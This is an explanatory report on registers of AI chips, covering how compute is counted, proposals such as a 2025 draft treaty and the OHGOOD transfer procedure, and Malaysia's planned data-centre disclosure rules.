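# Registries, allocation rules and transfer markets for AI chips

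## What a register of AI chips is for

A register of AI chips is an official record of which chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Governments have long kept such records for land, ships, aircraft and cars. Researchers have proposed one for the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, because advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing power ("compute"). A government needs to know who has compute before it can restrict it, share it out or charge for it. On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that his officials did not know which companies were importing AI chips, as The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

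### Chips, servers, clusters and data centres

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to do a large number of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example; Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same kind of work. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Chips of the H100's generation sold for about $25,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which bases this estimate on sales figures that Nvidia's chief executive disclosed.

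Few buyers run a chip on its own. Manufacturers mount chips in servers, which are complete computers with their own memory and network connections. An H100 server commonly holds eight chips, and most of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips go into racks of 72. Servers joined by fast links form a cluster, a set of chips that can work on one task, such as training a single model. A data centre is the building that houses the servers, with its power supply and cooling. It may hold several clusters, rented to different companies, and many ordinary computers not used for AI. One large example is Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which was due to have a million of the company's own Trainium2 chips running for the AI company Anthropic by January 2026, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

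Chips, clusters and data centres are different kinds of entry in a register. A chip can be shipped out of the country in a box. A cluster exists only while its chips are kept connected, and a data centre stays in place while the hardware inside it changes every few years.

### How to count compute

Counting chips, the obvious unit for a register, is misleading when the models differ in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power of those shipments doubled. Computing power grew more than the number of chips because the newer chips were faster.

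One remedy is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database takes the peak number of dense 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies the result by the number of chips. "8-bit" means that each number in the calculation takes up eight binary digits. "Dense" means that the chip performs every operation; makers also advertise higher speeds that assume it can skip some of the zeros. On Epoch AI's ratios, a holding of 10,000 H100-equivalents could consist of any of the following:

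| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPUv7 | about 2.3 | about 4,300 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 0.67 | about 15,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 (China) | about 0.26 | about 38,500 |

US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,832 (1,979 times 8). At 16 bits the chip runs at half the speed, so the TPP is the same. The rules multiply by bit length so that the rating hardly depends on which number format the maker quotes.

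In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, set a threshold of 12 million TPP in a rule on renting compute to Chinese companies. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is 758 H100s, or about 95 servers of eight chips each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) rounds this to 750 H100s.

Some AI rules are based instead on the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 29 days to do this at its full rated 8-bit speed, or 73 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed. With 1,000 H100s, it would take eight years even at full speed. A register shows how fast a holder's chips can calculate, but not how long they have been running or what they have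 been used for. It can therefore show that a small holder is unlikely to have carried out a very large training run, unless the holder rented more chips elsewhere, but it cannot show that a large holder has carried one out.

None of these units is exact. The H200 and H100 have the same rated speed and the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, which makes it better for running large models. Epoch AI now publishes a separate index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A register kept only in H100-equivalents would have left out much of that growth.

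Published specifications also disagree. The three figures that Epoch AI lists for the Siyuan 590 imply that each chip counts as 0.26 to 0.35 of an H100, so the roughly 110,000 units sold in 2025 could amount to between 29,000 and 38,000 H100-equivalents. The register's keeper would have to set an official rating for each model before calculating a total, and should ideally record the model and number of chips as well as the converted total.

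### Register, licence, quota and permit

Discussions of compute policy often confuse registers, licences, quotas and tradable permits. Suppose a country wants no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents on its territory. Its register records that company A holds 30,000 at one site and company B holds 50,000 at another. The register by itself forbids nothing. A licence permits a single act, such as B importing 5,000 more from a named supplier. The office that grants it need not know what B already owns, and may never learn what happens to the chips two years later. The quota is the ceiling of 100,000, or the share of it that the government assigns to each company. Under a system of tradable permits, the government makes those shares property that companies can sell. If A has permits for 40,000 and uses 30,000, it can sell the rest to B at whatever price they agree, without changing the national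 total.

Actual rules combine licences and quotas in different ways. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) set a yearly quota of 26.9 million TPP per recipient, about 1,700 H100s, that exporters could ship without applying for a licence. It belonged to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has since rescinded. The January 2026 US policy on sales to China makes a quota a condition of the licence. The applicant must show that its exports will not exceed half of the TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains. Neither rule created a right that could be sold.

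Both limits apply to shipments, so shipping records are enough to enforce them. A limit on holdings is harder to enforce because companies resell chips, move them between subsidiaries and scrap them. The authority therefore needs a register with a running balance for each holder. A permit market needs the same register, since a permit is worth little if its owner can hold extra chips unnoticed. Licensing can work without a register, though not very well.

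### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Much of the framework for this subject comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from universities, institutes and the AI company OpenAI. It names three things a government can do through compute.

Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. The main example at the time was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit rating. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If it had lasted, it would have produced a small register of very large American clusters.

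Allocation means changing who gets compute. Export controls restrict some countries' access, and public programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource give compute to academics who could not pay the market price. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues describe a more ambitious version in their summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, in which a government or an alliance could buy a large reserve of compute and use it to speed up or slow down AI progress as a whole. Enforcement means using compute to ensure that rules are followed, for instance by building chips that can link up with only a limited number of others, or by requiring several parties to agree before a risky training run can start.

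Sastry and colleagues classify the chip register as a visibility measure, but acknowledge that their three categories of visibility, allocation and enforcement overlap. A regulator that withholds chips from a company for breaking safety rules is both allocating and enforcing. In practice, allocation and enforcement depend on visibility, because no one can ration or confiscate chips without knowing where they are.

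The paper gives four reasons why chips make a better handle for government than the other ingredients of AI.

Large clusters are detectable. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such a site needs building permits and a grid connection, and it shows up on satellite images. But according to the paper, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, so a satellite image does little to show whether a site contains AI chips.

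Chips are also excludable, which means whoever has one can keep others from using it. This is not true of data and algorithms once they are published; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. But the power to exclude others from a chip belongs to whoever physically runs it, often a cloud company renting it out, so a government has to act through that operator.

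Chips are quantifiable, unlike a research team's talent, because an inspector can count them and look up their specifications. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading chips, which gives a register an obvious place to start.

These are good reasons to think governments can count chips, but Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the count may not track danger. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, and some specialised systems never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, a number that 1,000 H100s running at their full 8-bit rating could perform in about 14 hours. A register aimed at large holders would miss a dangerous model of that size, and extending it far enough to catch one would bring in a great many harmless users. Heim and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing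 altogether. They also warn that control over compute can entrench governments and companies that are already powerful, and they invite readers to be suspicious of their paper because several of them worked at OpenAI.

### The 2024 proposal for an international register

Sastry and colleagues sketch the register in a few paragraphs, building on work that other researchers published in 2023. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would have to report every transfer of the most advanced AI chips to a ledger. Auditors would check the ledger for chips held by someone other than the recorded owner, so that the authorities could hold somebody liable. Factories, packaging firms and cloud companies would each account for the chips they handle. Every chip would carry a unique identifier from the day it was made.

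The paper leaves open how to attach such an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. It gives a firmer answer on "ghost chips", which a factory makes but never reports. It argues that advanced chips are so hard to produce that a secret factory is unlikely, and that inspectors could monitor the output of known factories through instruments on the production machines or by tracking purchases of materials. This argument covers new chips but not the millions already in use, which left the factory before anyone kept a register.

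The authors are torn about privacy. They want to know what a corrupt or oppressive government might do with the information, and whether small buyers could be exempt, before anyone sets up a register. But they also point out that American businesses already have to report cash payments above $10,000 to the tax authorities. A single H100 costs more than twice that. The comparison is fair for the burden on sellers, but spies would be much more interested in the locations of a country's largest clusters than in records of cash payments.

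### What exists in late 2026

Governments have built parts of this. The United States licenses exports of advanced chips, and on 19 November 2026 it extended the requirement to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. Licence applicants must add up the TPP of all the chips in a shipment, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. Chips bound for US-headquartered companies in those five countries need no licence if the exporter reports them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose the chips they import. No country keeps a register that tracks each chip from the factory through every later owner, or has issued tradable compute permits.

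## What the register records and how the first count is made

An office that sets up a register of AI chips has to decide whether each entry stands for a chip, a server, a cluster or a data centre. The choice determines which later changes the office will notice.

### Chip, server, cluster or data centre

If every chip has its own entry, the office can record that a chip has left its server or crossed a border. But the register would be large, since the world has about 20 million AI chips. A plain list of chips also doesn't show which of them work together, so it is hard to judge what their holder could train.

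Registering servers instead of individual chips would cut the number of entries by a factor of eight or more. But technicians can move chips between servers, and the label on a server's case is weak evidence of what is inside. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for real ones already shipped to China (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

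Governments worry about the ability to train powerful models, and the cluster is the unit that corresponds most closely to it. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, used this unit and covered machines in one data centre joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. But a cluster, unlike a chip, has no serial number, and its register entry becomes obsolete once the owner disconnects the machines.

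Of the things a register could record, data centres are the easiest to find and the slowest to change. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest registering every data centre that draws more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. They would include centres that hold no AI chips now but could house them later. They cite estimates that there are thousands to tens of thousands of data centres of that size worldwide. An entry for a building does not change when chips are removed from it.

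Scher and Thiergart would keep both kinds of register but rely mainly on the one for chips. A hidden site with 5,000 H100s needs about six megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and some 500 data centres already have more than ten. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same computing power becomes easier to hide each year. Developers are also learning to train a single model across distant sites, so twenty sites of 5,000 chips might do the work of one with 100,000. The chips, however, come from fewer than twenty factories. This is a strong argument for relying on the chip register to track chips that have not yet left the factory, but an inspector's best lead to chips already in use is often the building that houses them.

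### The fields of an entry

Proposals differ widely in what they would record. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) has one of the longest lists, for a central database that would track each chip from manufacture. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has a shorter list, for chip clusters. Malaysia's government has announced only the outline of its planned disclosure law.

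| Field | Central database (2025 proposal) | Draft treaty (2025) | Malaysia's plan (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Serial number | Serial number or similar, where available | Not announced |
| Chips | One entry per chip | Type and quantity | Number imported |
| Owner or operator | Present and past owners | None | Operator |
| Site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Links between chips | No | Yes | Not announced |
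| Use or users | Declared purpose | None | Customer information |
| Electricity | No | No | Yes |

Scher and Thiergart warn that identifying chips by ordinary serial numbers will not stop a determined cheat. A secret key inside the chip, which the chip uses to sign messages, is harder to copy. The H100 has such a key, but outsiders do not know how well it would resist a government laboratory with physical access to the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to three years to make chip identification secure, so a register started now would depend on ordinary serial numbers for most of its entries.

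The draft treaty sets the H100's TPP at 15,824, slightly below the 15,832 calculated from Nvidia's 8-bit performance figure. The difference is only rounding, but a legal limit has to use a single figure.

The owner, the operator and the user of a chip may be three different companies. For example, a leasing firm can own a cluster that a cloud company runs and an AI developer rents. The authorities need the owner's name to know whom to hold liable and the operator's name to know who can switch the chips off. The user's name is the best clue of the three to what the chips are for, but users can change from hour to hour, so a register could realistically list only the main ones. The draft treaty's register has no field for the owner, operator or user. Inspectors could use it to find out where to go, but nobody could use it alone to add up what one company holds.

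Every entry also needs a date, because holdings change. Under the draft treaty, governments would update the register at least every 90 days. The closest current US practice is the Data Center Validated End User programme, which covers data centres that BIS has approved in advance to receive chips. Its members must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

### Registering chips at the factory

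The idea of a chip register goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which calls it a "chip-owner directory". Shavit wanted governments to be able to check that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model.

Shavit's directory starts by counting what the factories produce. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with fine enough detail for efficient AI training. Each plant sends its wafers, the discs that carry many unfinished chips, to other firms for cutting and packaging. These firms are more scattered, so every holder has to account for what it receives, and the last recorded holder is responsible for anything that goes missing. When the finished chip reaches its final owner, the directory links the chip's identifier to the owner's name. Somebody must update the entry if the owner resells the chip or it breaks. Shavit would exempt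 individuals who buy a few data-centre chips, as long as they remain a small part of the market.

Inspectors draw a random sample of chips from the directory, visit them, check that the recorded owner still has each one and read a log of its activity. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculated that about 232,000 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching any training run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the number of chips, and Epoch AI now counts about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed. More inspectors would solve that problem, but they would not find chips missing from the directory, because they sample only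 from it.

### Registering chips at the border

A country without chip factories can start its count with imports. Exports from the United States are recorded in several places. The exporter files shipment details electronically before the goods leave, and BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read them. Licence applications list quantities and end users, carriers issue waybills, and warehouses log what they receive. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors match these documents for a random sample of chips.

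The documents have two defects as a source for a first count. US records show the total ever shipped to a customer, but not how much the customer still has. They are also hard to follow past the first sale. Some companies buy directly from Nvidia, others from server builders such as Dell or Lenovo, and others through a handful of big distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. Tracing a chip through that network means asking for company records in several countries, which Avellar and Grunewald consider infeasible to do for every chip. They would use the documents mainly to check that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not themselves selling to forbidden customers.

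### Declaring chips already in use

Most of the first count has to come from owners, who would declare the chips they already have. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's public data to estimate how much a government would know before asking them. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million to a named company. It attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. But it had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total, or about three million chips.

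Public sources are therefore much better at showing who owns chips than where they are. This gap somewhat overstates how hard the chips are to locate, because Epoch AI was looking only for very large sites and could not compel anyone to answer. A government could demand addresses from the named companies and compare the replies with the makers' sales records. The last few million chips would be harder to find, because the government may not know who owns them.

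Scher and Thiergart nevertheless rate the feasibility of a chip register as "High", meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle, and estimate that it would take less than a year. Owners would report their chips and where they are, and each sale would require an update. A data-centre register gets the same rating. The time estimate assumes that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes chip registers as feasible in the near term, and compares them to the accounts that nuclear plants keep of their uranium and plutonium.

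These ratings are reasonable for the database and the reporting rules, but less useful for estimating how long it takes to find owners who would rather not report. Scher and Thiergart themselves expect the start to be difficult because millions of chips are already in use and there is no central record of them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, likewise considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold.

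The register is a popular idea among researchers. Seven of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. The seven are not fully independent, because Aaron Scher is the lead author of two.

### The draft treaty of 2025

The draft treaty is the most detailed plan for a first count. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and they want a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building it until it is safe. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about 1/500 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. The register is meant to let each side check that the other is keeping to the ban.

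Each entry in this register describes a "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s or more memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or networked to work on a task together. Two eight-chip H100 servers are not covered because they only equal 16 H100s. Two eight-chip H200 servers have the same computing power but 2,256 gigabytes of memory, so their owner would have to register them.

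The paper sets the limit at 16 chips as a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would exceed the limit by accident. Running at half their rated 8-bit speed, these chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. According to the paper, clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, clusters of 1,000 may or may not be, and clusters of fewer than 100 are likely to be hard to find.

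Once the treaty was in force, each government would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, gather them at declared sites and submit the register to the coalition's technical body. Large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into shared, secured buildings, but would still own the chips and could use them remotely. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction, since someone might repair it.

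Any planned transfer of chips, domestic or international, would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and inspectors could observe it. For a shipment between countries, both governments would arrange with the technical body the route, the custody of the chips in transit and their receipt. New chips would be monitored from the factory until they were installed at a declared site. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips.

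The 120-day deadline does not fit the timetable in the paper's appendix. The table below compares that timetable with the time a cluster of each size would need to carry out a forbidden training run.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Planned date for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
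| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

On this timetable, the register due on day 120 would still lack many clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. The delay is less serious than it seems because the authorities would reach clusters of each size at about the time one could finish a forbidden run, except for the very largest, which are also the easiest to find. This holds only if every cluster works alone, since several small clusters sharing a training run could finish it before the authorities registered them.

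### Why the authors insist on counting existing chips

Scher and colleagues argue for registering existing chips as well as new ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unregistered chips, whatever their share of the total. Registering only new chips and waiting for the old ones to wear out would be much simpler, and production is growing so fast that existing chips will soon be a small share of the world's computing power. But by a rough calculation, half a percent of 20 million chips is 100,000, and 100,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in about three hours.

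They also reject a voluntary count, because some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. They don't trust software that reports a chip's location remotely, because an owner can decline to install it. They argue that, with current technology, inspectors need to reach the chips, so they need to know where the chips are.

The argument is convincing for a ban that a single hidden cluster could break, but much weaker for other uses of a register. If a government wants to charge a fee on compute or divide it among companies, missing half a percent of the chips reduces the revenue or the total to be shared by about half a percent. Such a government could register new chips and large declared sites first, then add the rest over several years. Barnett, who is also one of the treaty's authors, accepts that such strict measures are less useful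 to governments willing to tolerate less certainty.

### Splitting a holding to stay under the threshold

Suppose a company has 15 H100s at each of three sites. If a 16-chip rule applies to each site separately, the company has nothing to report. At the treaty's assumed speed, one site would take about 780 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The three sites would take about 260 days if they could work together without losing speed.

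The draft treaty covers part of this case. It counts sites as one cluster if fast links connect them or if they are networked for a joint task. It also forbids breaking up a cluster to avoid the rule, or rotating chips between sites to defeat monitoring. But a company that bought its chips in batches of 15 from the beginning has not broken up a cluster, and inspectors would have little reason to ask about it, since none of its sites is on the register.

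The direct remedy is to add up holdings by owner. Anyone who owns or controls more than 16 H100-equivalents in total would have to list every site, including the company with 45. This requires an owner field, which the treaty's register lacks, and a rule that counts a subsidiary's chips as the parent's. Otherwise the company could avoid registering by splitting its chips among three subsidiaries with 15 each. The total would also cover harmless holders, such as a university with four chips in each of five departments. The burden on the university is small if it only has to fill in a form, but large if it must move its chips to a guarded building.

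Splitting chips across sites is a greater worry with governments than with small companies. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state that spreads 100,000 H100s over twenty data centres. They think a determined state would pay for this even if it made training 30% more expensive. Earlier work, they note, called the practice "structured training", by analogy with tricks in the finance industry. A low threshold makes splitting far more laborious, though still possible. With no more than 15 chips at each site, the same state would need almost 6,700 sites.

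### Why a fixed threshold ages

A threshold set in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips, but it still goes out of date because the same money buys more H100-equivalents every year, about 1.3 times as many by the estimate Scher and Thiergart use. At that rate, the $500,000 that bought 16 in 2025 would buy 35 after three years. A threshold meant to exempt hobbyists and small laboratories would gradually come to cover them.

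Better algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third each year. To give the same protection, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two and 0.6 after three, at which point the owner of a single H100 would have to register it. The rate is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and at the top of that range the threshold would have to fall to about a quarter of an H100 within a year.

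No register could keep up with a falling threshold for long. Finding small sites is already the weakest part of the proposals, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and a register of single chips would have to cover offices and homes. To deal with this, the draft treaty would let the head of the technical body change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's governing council approved it. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, so that the threshold goes out of date more slowly. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and a country that only wants to know who has its chips would be very unlikely to do so.

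A government that cares mainly about the leading models of the day could instead register only the largest holders and raise the threshold as their clusters grow. Better algorithms also help the largest companies, so whoever has the most compute will probably still have the most capable models. A rising threshold is inadequate if the government fears a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a biological weapon, because each year more people outside the register could reach that level.

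Proposals also use different units. Among those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, thresholds range from 16 H100s to 10^18 operations per second. The second threshold equals about 1,000 H100s at 16-bit speed but about 500 at 8-bit speed, so a rule that doesn't specify the number format is ambiguous by a factor of two.

### Malaysia's first count

Malaysia is now attempting a first count of this kind nationally. The Vanguard USA, citing the national news agency Bernama, reported that the country had approved 117 data-centre projects by 12 November 2026 and that 55 of them were operating. On that day the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that the law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He also wanted to know each centre's location and the companies behind it. The number of sites is manageable, because one official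 visiting a site every working day could visit all 55 operating centres in eleven weeks.

The disclosure duty is not yet law. Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Johari has since narrowed the duty to chips under US export controls. A data centre with only Chinese-made accelerators would have nothing to declare, so the register would help enforce American rules more than it would measure Malaysia's computing power.

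The planned import figure could also overstate the number of chips in Malaysia unless the authorities subtracted those that had left. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, brought in chips and later shipped them abroad. Serial numbers would help, but The Vanguard USA, citing the technology site Tom's Hardware, reports that the minister did not say whether operators would have to declare them, or even the chip models. Tom's Hardware also argued that electricity data could expose discrepancies but could hardly be used to count the chips in a building.

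Johari has asked the United States for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's AI chips into Malaysia, because his officials do not have their names. According to The Straits Times, officials need the names to create entries in a public registry and to check whether the equipment later moves elsewhere. The list would be a useful start, but if it comes from Nvidia's sales records, it may name a server builder or distributor instead of the data centre, which Malaysia needs to identify. Those records would also show what companies bought, which may differ from what they still have.

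Finding out who uses the chips will be harder still. In November the ministry had no details from operators about their China-based customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, called this understandable, according to an article in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, republished by The Straits Times. Operators had never had to disclose such information, and most had promised their clients confidentiality. Some operators rent out only space, power and cooling, and may not know who ultimately uses the machines. The ministry was also still checking Speedmatrix, the local subsidiary of the Singapore company Megaspeed, which faces allegations of channelling chips to Chinese users. Tan recommended giving operators a secure, confidential way to report.

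Data centre operators have less time than the legislators. Under the US rule of 19 November, operators that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China must obtain a US licence by about mid-February 2027.

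## How a change of owner is recorded, and who may read the register

A count of AI chips goes out of date as soon as someone sells a server. To keep it accurate, the office needs a report of every later change and a way to check each report. The most detailed procedure so far comes from a proposal for an international non-profit body called OHGOOD, short for the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database. The procedure covers sales, rentals and destruction, but not what the office should do when two reports conflict.

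### One server from sale to scrapping

Suppose a distributor sells a server with eight H100s, worth about $200,000, to a cloud company in Malaysia. Under OHGOOD's procedure, both companies would ideally report the sale, within about seven days. The buyer's confirmation is essential because without it, a seller could send the server elsewhere and name any company as the new owner. Each company would have proved its identity and declared who ultimately controls it when it opened its account.

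If the distributor reports the sale and the cloud company does not confirm it, the office should leave the distributor's name on the entry. The last recorded holder would stay responsible for the server, as in Shavit's directory and Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). This gives the distributor a good reason to chase the missing confirmation. If the cloud company reports a purchase that the distributor denies, one of them may be hiding a theft or using a copied serial number, and the office should send an inspector.

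Two matching reports prove little when the buyer is a front company. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on compute policy, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a third country, which imports the chips legally. The smugglers then relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. Checking a company's identity carefully when it opens its account therefore protects better against smuggling than requiring a second report.

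A year later, the cloud company moves the server to another data centre. If a different company runs the new site, that company can confirm the arrival. If the cloud company runs both sites, the office has only the owner's statement and the carrier's paperwork. If the old site records a departure and the new one records no arrival, the owner should have to present the server by a fixed date. The draft treaty of 2025 would go further and require approval before the move.

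The proposed US Chip Security Act would add a source of information that doesn't depend on the owner. It would require the Commerce Department to introduce location checks for advanced chips and manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but Congress had not yet passed it.

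Next, the cloud company leases the whole server to an AI developer for two years. The owner stays the same, but the developer now decides what the chips do. Under OHGOOD's procedure, the office would learn of the lease within about seven days of its start, and of any extension or early end. The developer could authorise the cloud company to make entries on its account, so nobody has to confirm an hourly rental by hand. If the developer denies the lease, the office should treat the cloud company as the user until the company produces a contract.

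US rules already treat some changes of use as transfers. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that if a data centre starts supplying companies from China or other embargoed countries with more than 12 million TPP of compute, BIS considers this a transfer within the country, even if the chips have not moved. One server is far below that threshold, so an office would notice the change only by adding up all the operator's leases.

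If the cloud company bought the server with a loan and stops paying, the bank may repossess it. If both parties had to confirm every change, a hostile or bankrupt borrower could block the entry. The bank should therefore be able to report the change alone, with the loan agreement or a court order as evidence, and the borrower should have a chance to object. During the dispute, the office can mark the ownership as contested and record the bank as the holder, so that someone is responsible for the server's location. The bank may also need a licence to sell the server, because the highest bidder could be a company that is not allowed to have the chips.

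When the owner eventually reports that it has scrapped the server, it could be hiding an unrecorded sale. Under the OHGOOD proposal, the loss of a large number of chips might prompt an investigation. Reports of scrapping should be rare, except from very secretive customers such as intelligence agencies, because companies that upgrade usually sell their old chips. A recycling firm or an inspector should confirm that each chip was destroyed. If the owner reports eight scrapped chips but the recycler received seven, the eighth should stay on the owner's account.

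### Approval before a sale or notice after it

Under stricter register laws, a sale has no legal effect until the office records it. Plan A, a proposed US-Chinese agreement on AI, comes close to this. Companies that bought AI chips would need government permission to resell them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026).

The main advantage of this design is that an honest buyer won't pay until the entry appears. But a backlog at the registry will delay ordinary trade, and courts in other countries may not recognise the rule. The design also does little to stop smugglers, who don't need a court to uphold their ownership once they have the chips.

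Under the looser design, the sale is valid as soon as the parties agree, and they must report it afterwards or risk a fine. The monthly reports that BIS now requires for some exports work this way. They are due by the first business day of the following month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An exporter that ships a server on 2 December 2026 can therefore wait until 4 January 2027 to report it. In those 33 days, the server could cross several borders. Under OHGOOD's seven-day deadline, the report would be due on 9 December.

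How well a duty to report a sale afterwards works depends on the penalty and the chance of being caught. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegally exporting about $126 million worth of chip-making machines, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). This was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allowed. The same formula would give a fine of $400,000 for a $200,000 server. That fine would deter a seller who thinks only of money and would earn an extra $100,000 by hiding the sale, provided the chance of being caught is above one in four. Criminal charges would add to the deterrent.

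A government that wants to prevent any forbidden transfer has to require approval in advance and accept the delays. Notice after the transfer is enough if the government only needs to compile statistics or charge an annual fee.

### How the aircraft register rewards lenders for registering

The international register of aircraft finance gives companies a reason to register that doesn't depend on fines. The Cape Town Convention, the treaty that created it, protects parties with a claim on equipment that someone else is using. These parties may be lenders, lessors, or sellers who keep ownership until the buyer finishes paying, according to the text in the Government of Canada's *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment*. The treaty covers aircraft, railway rolling stock and space equipment, so AI chips would need a new agreement.

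Either the creditor or the borrower can register a claim with the other's written consent. The registrar records the date and time and makes the entry searchable, but does not have to check that the consent is genuine. The creditor must correct a wrong entry if the borrower demands it in writing.

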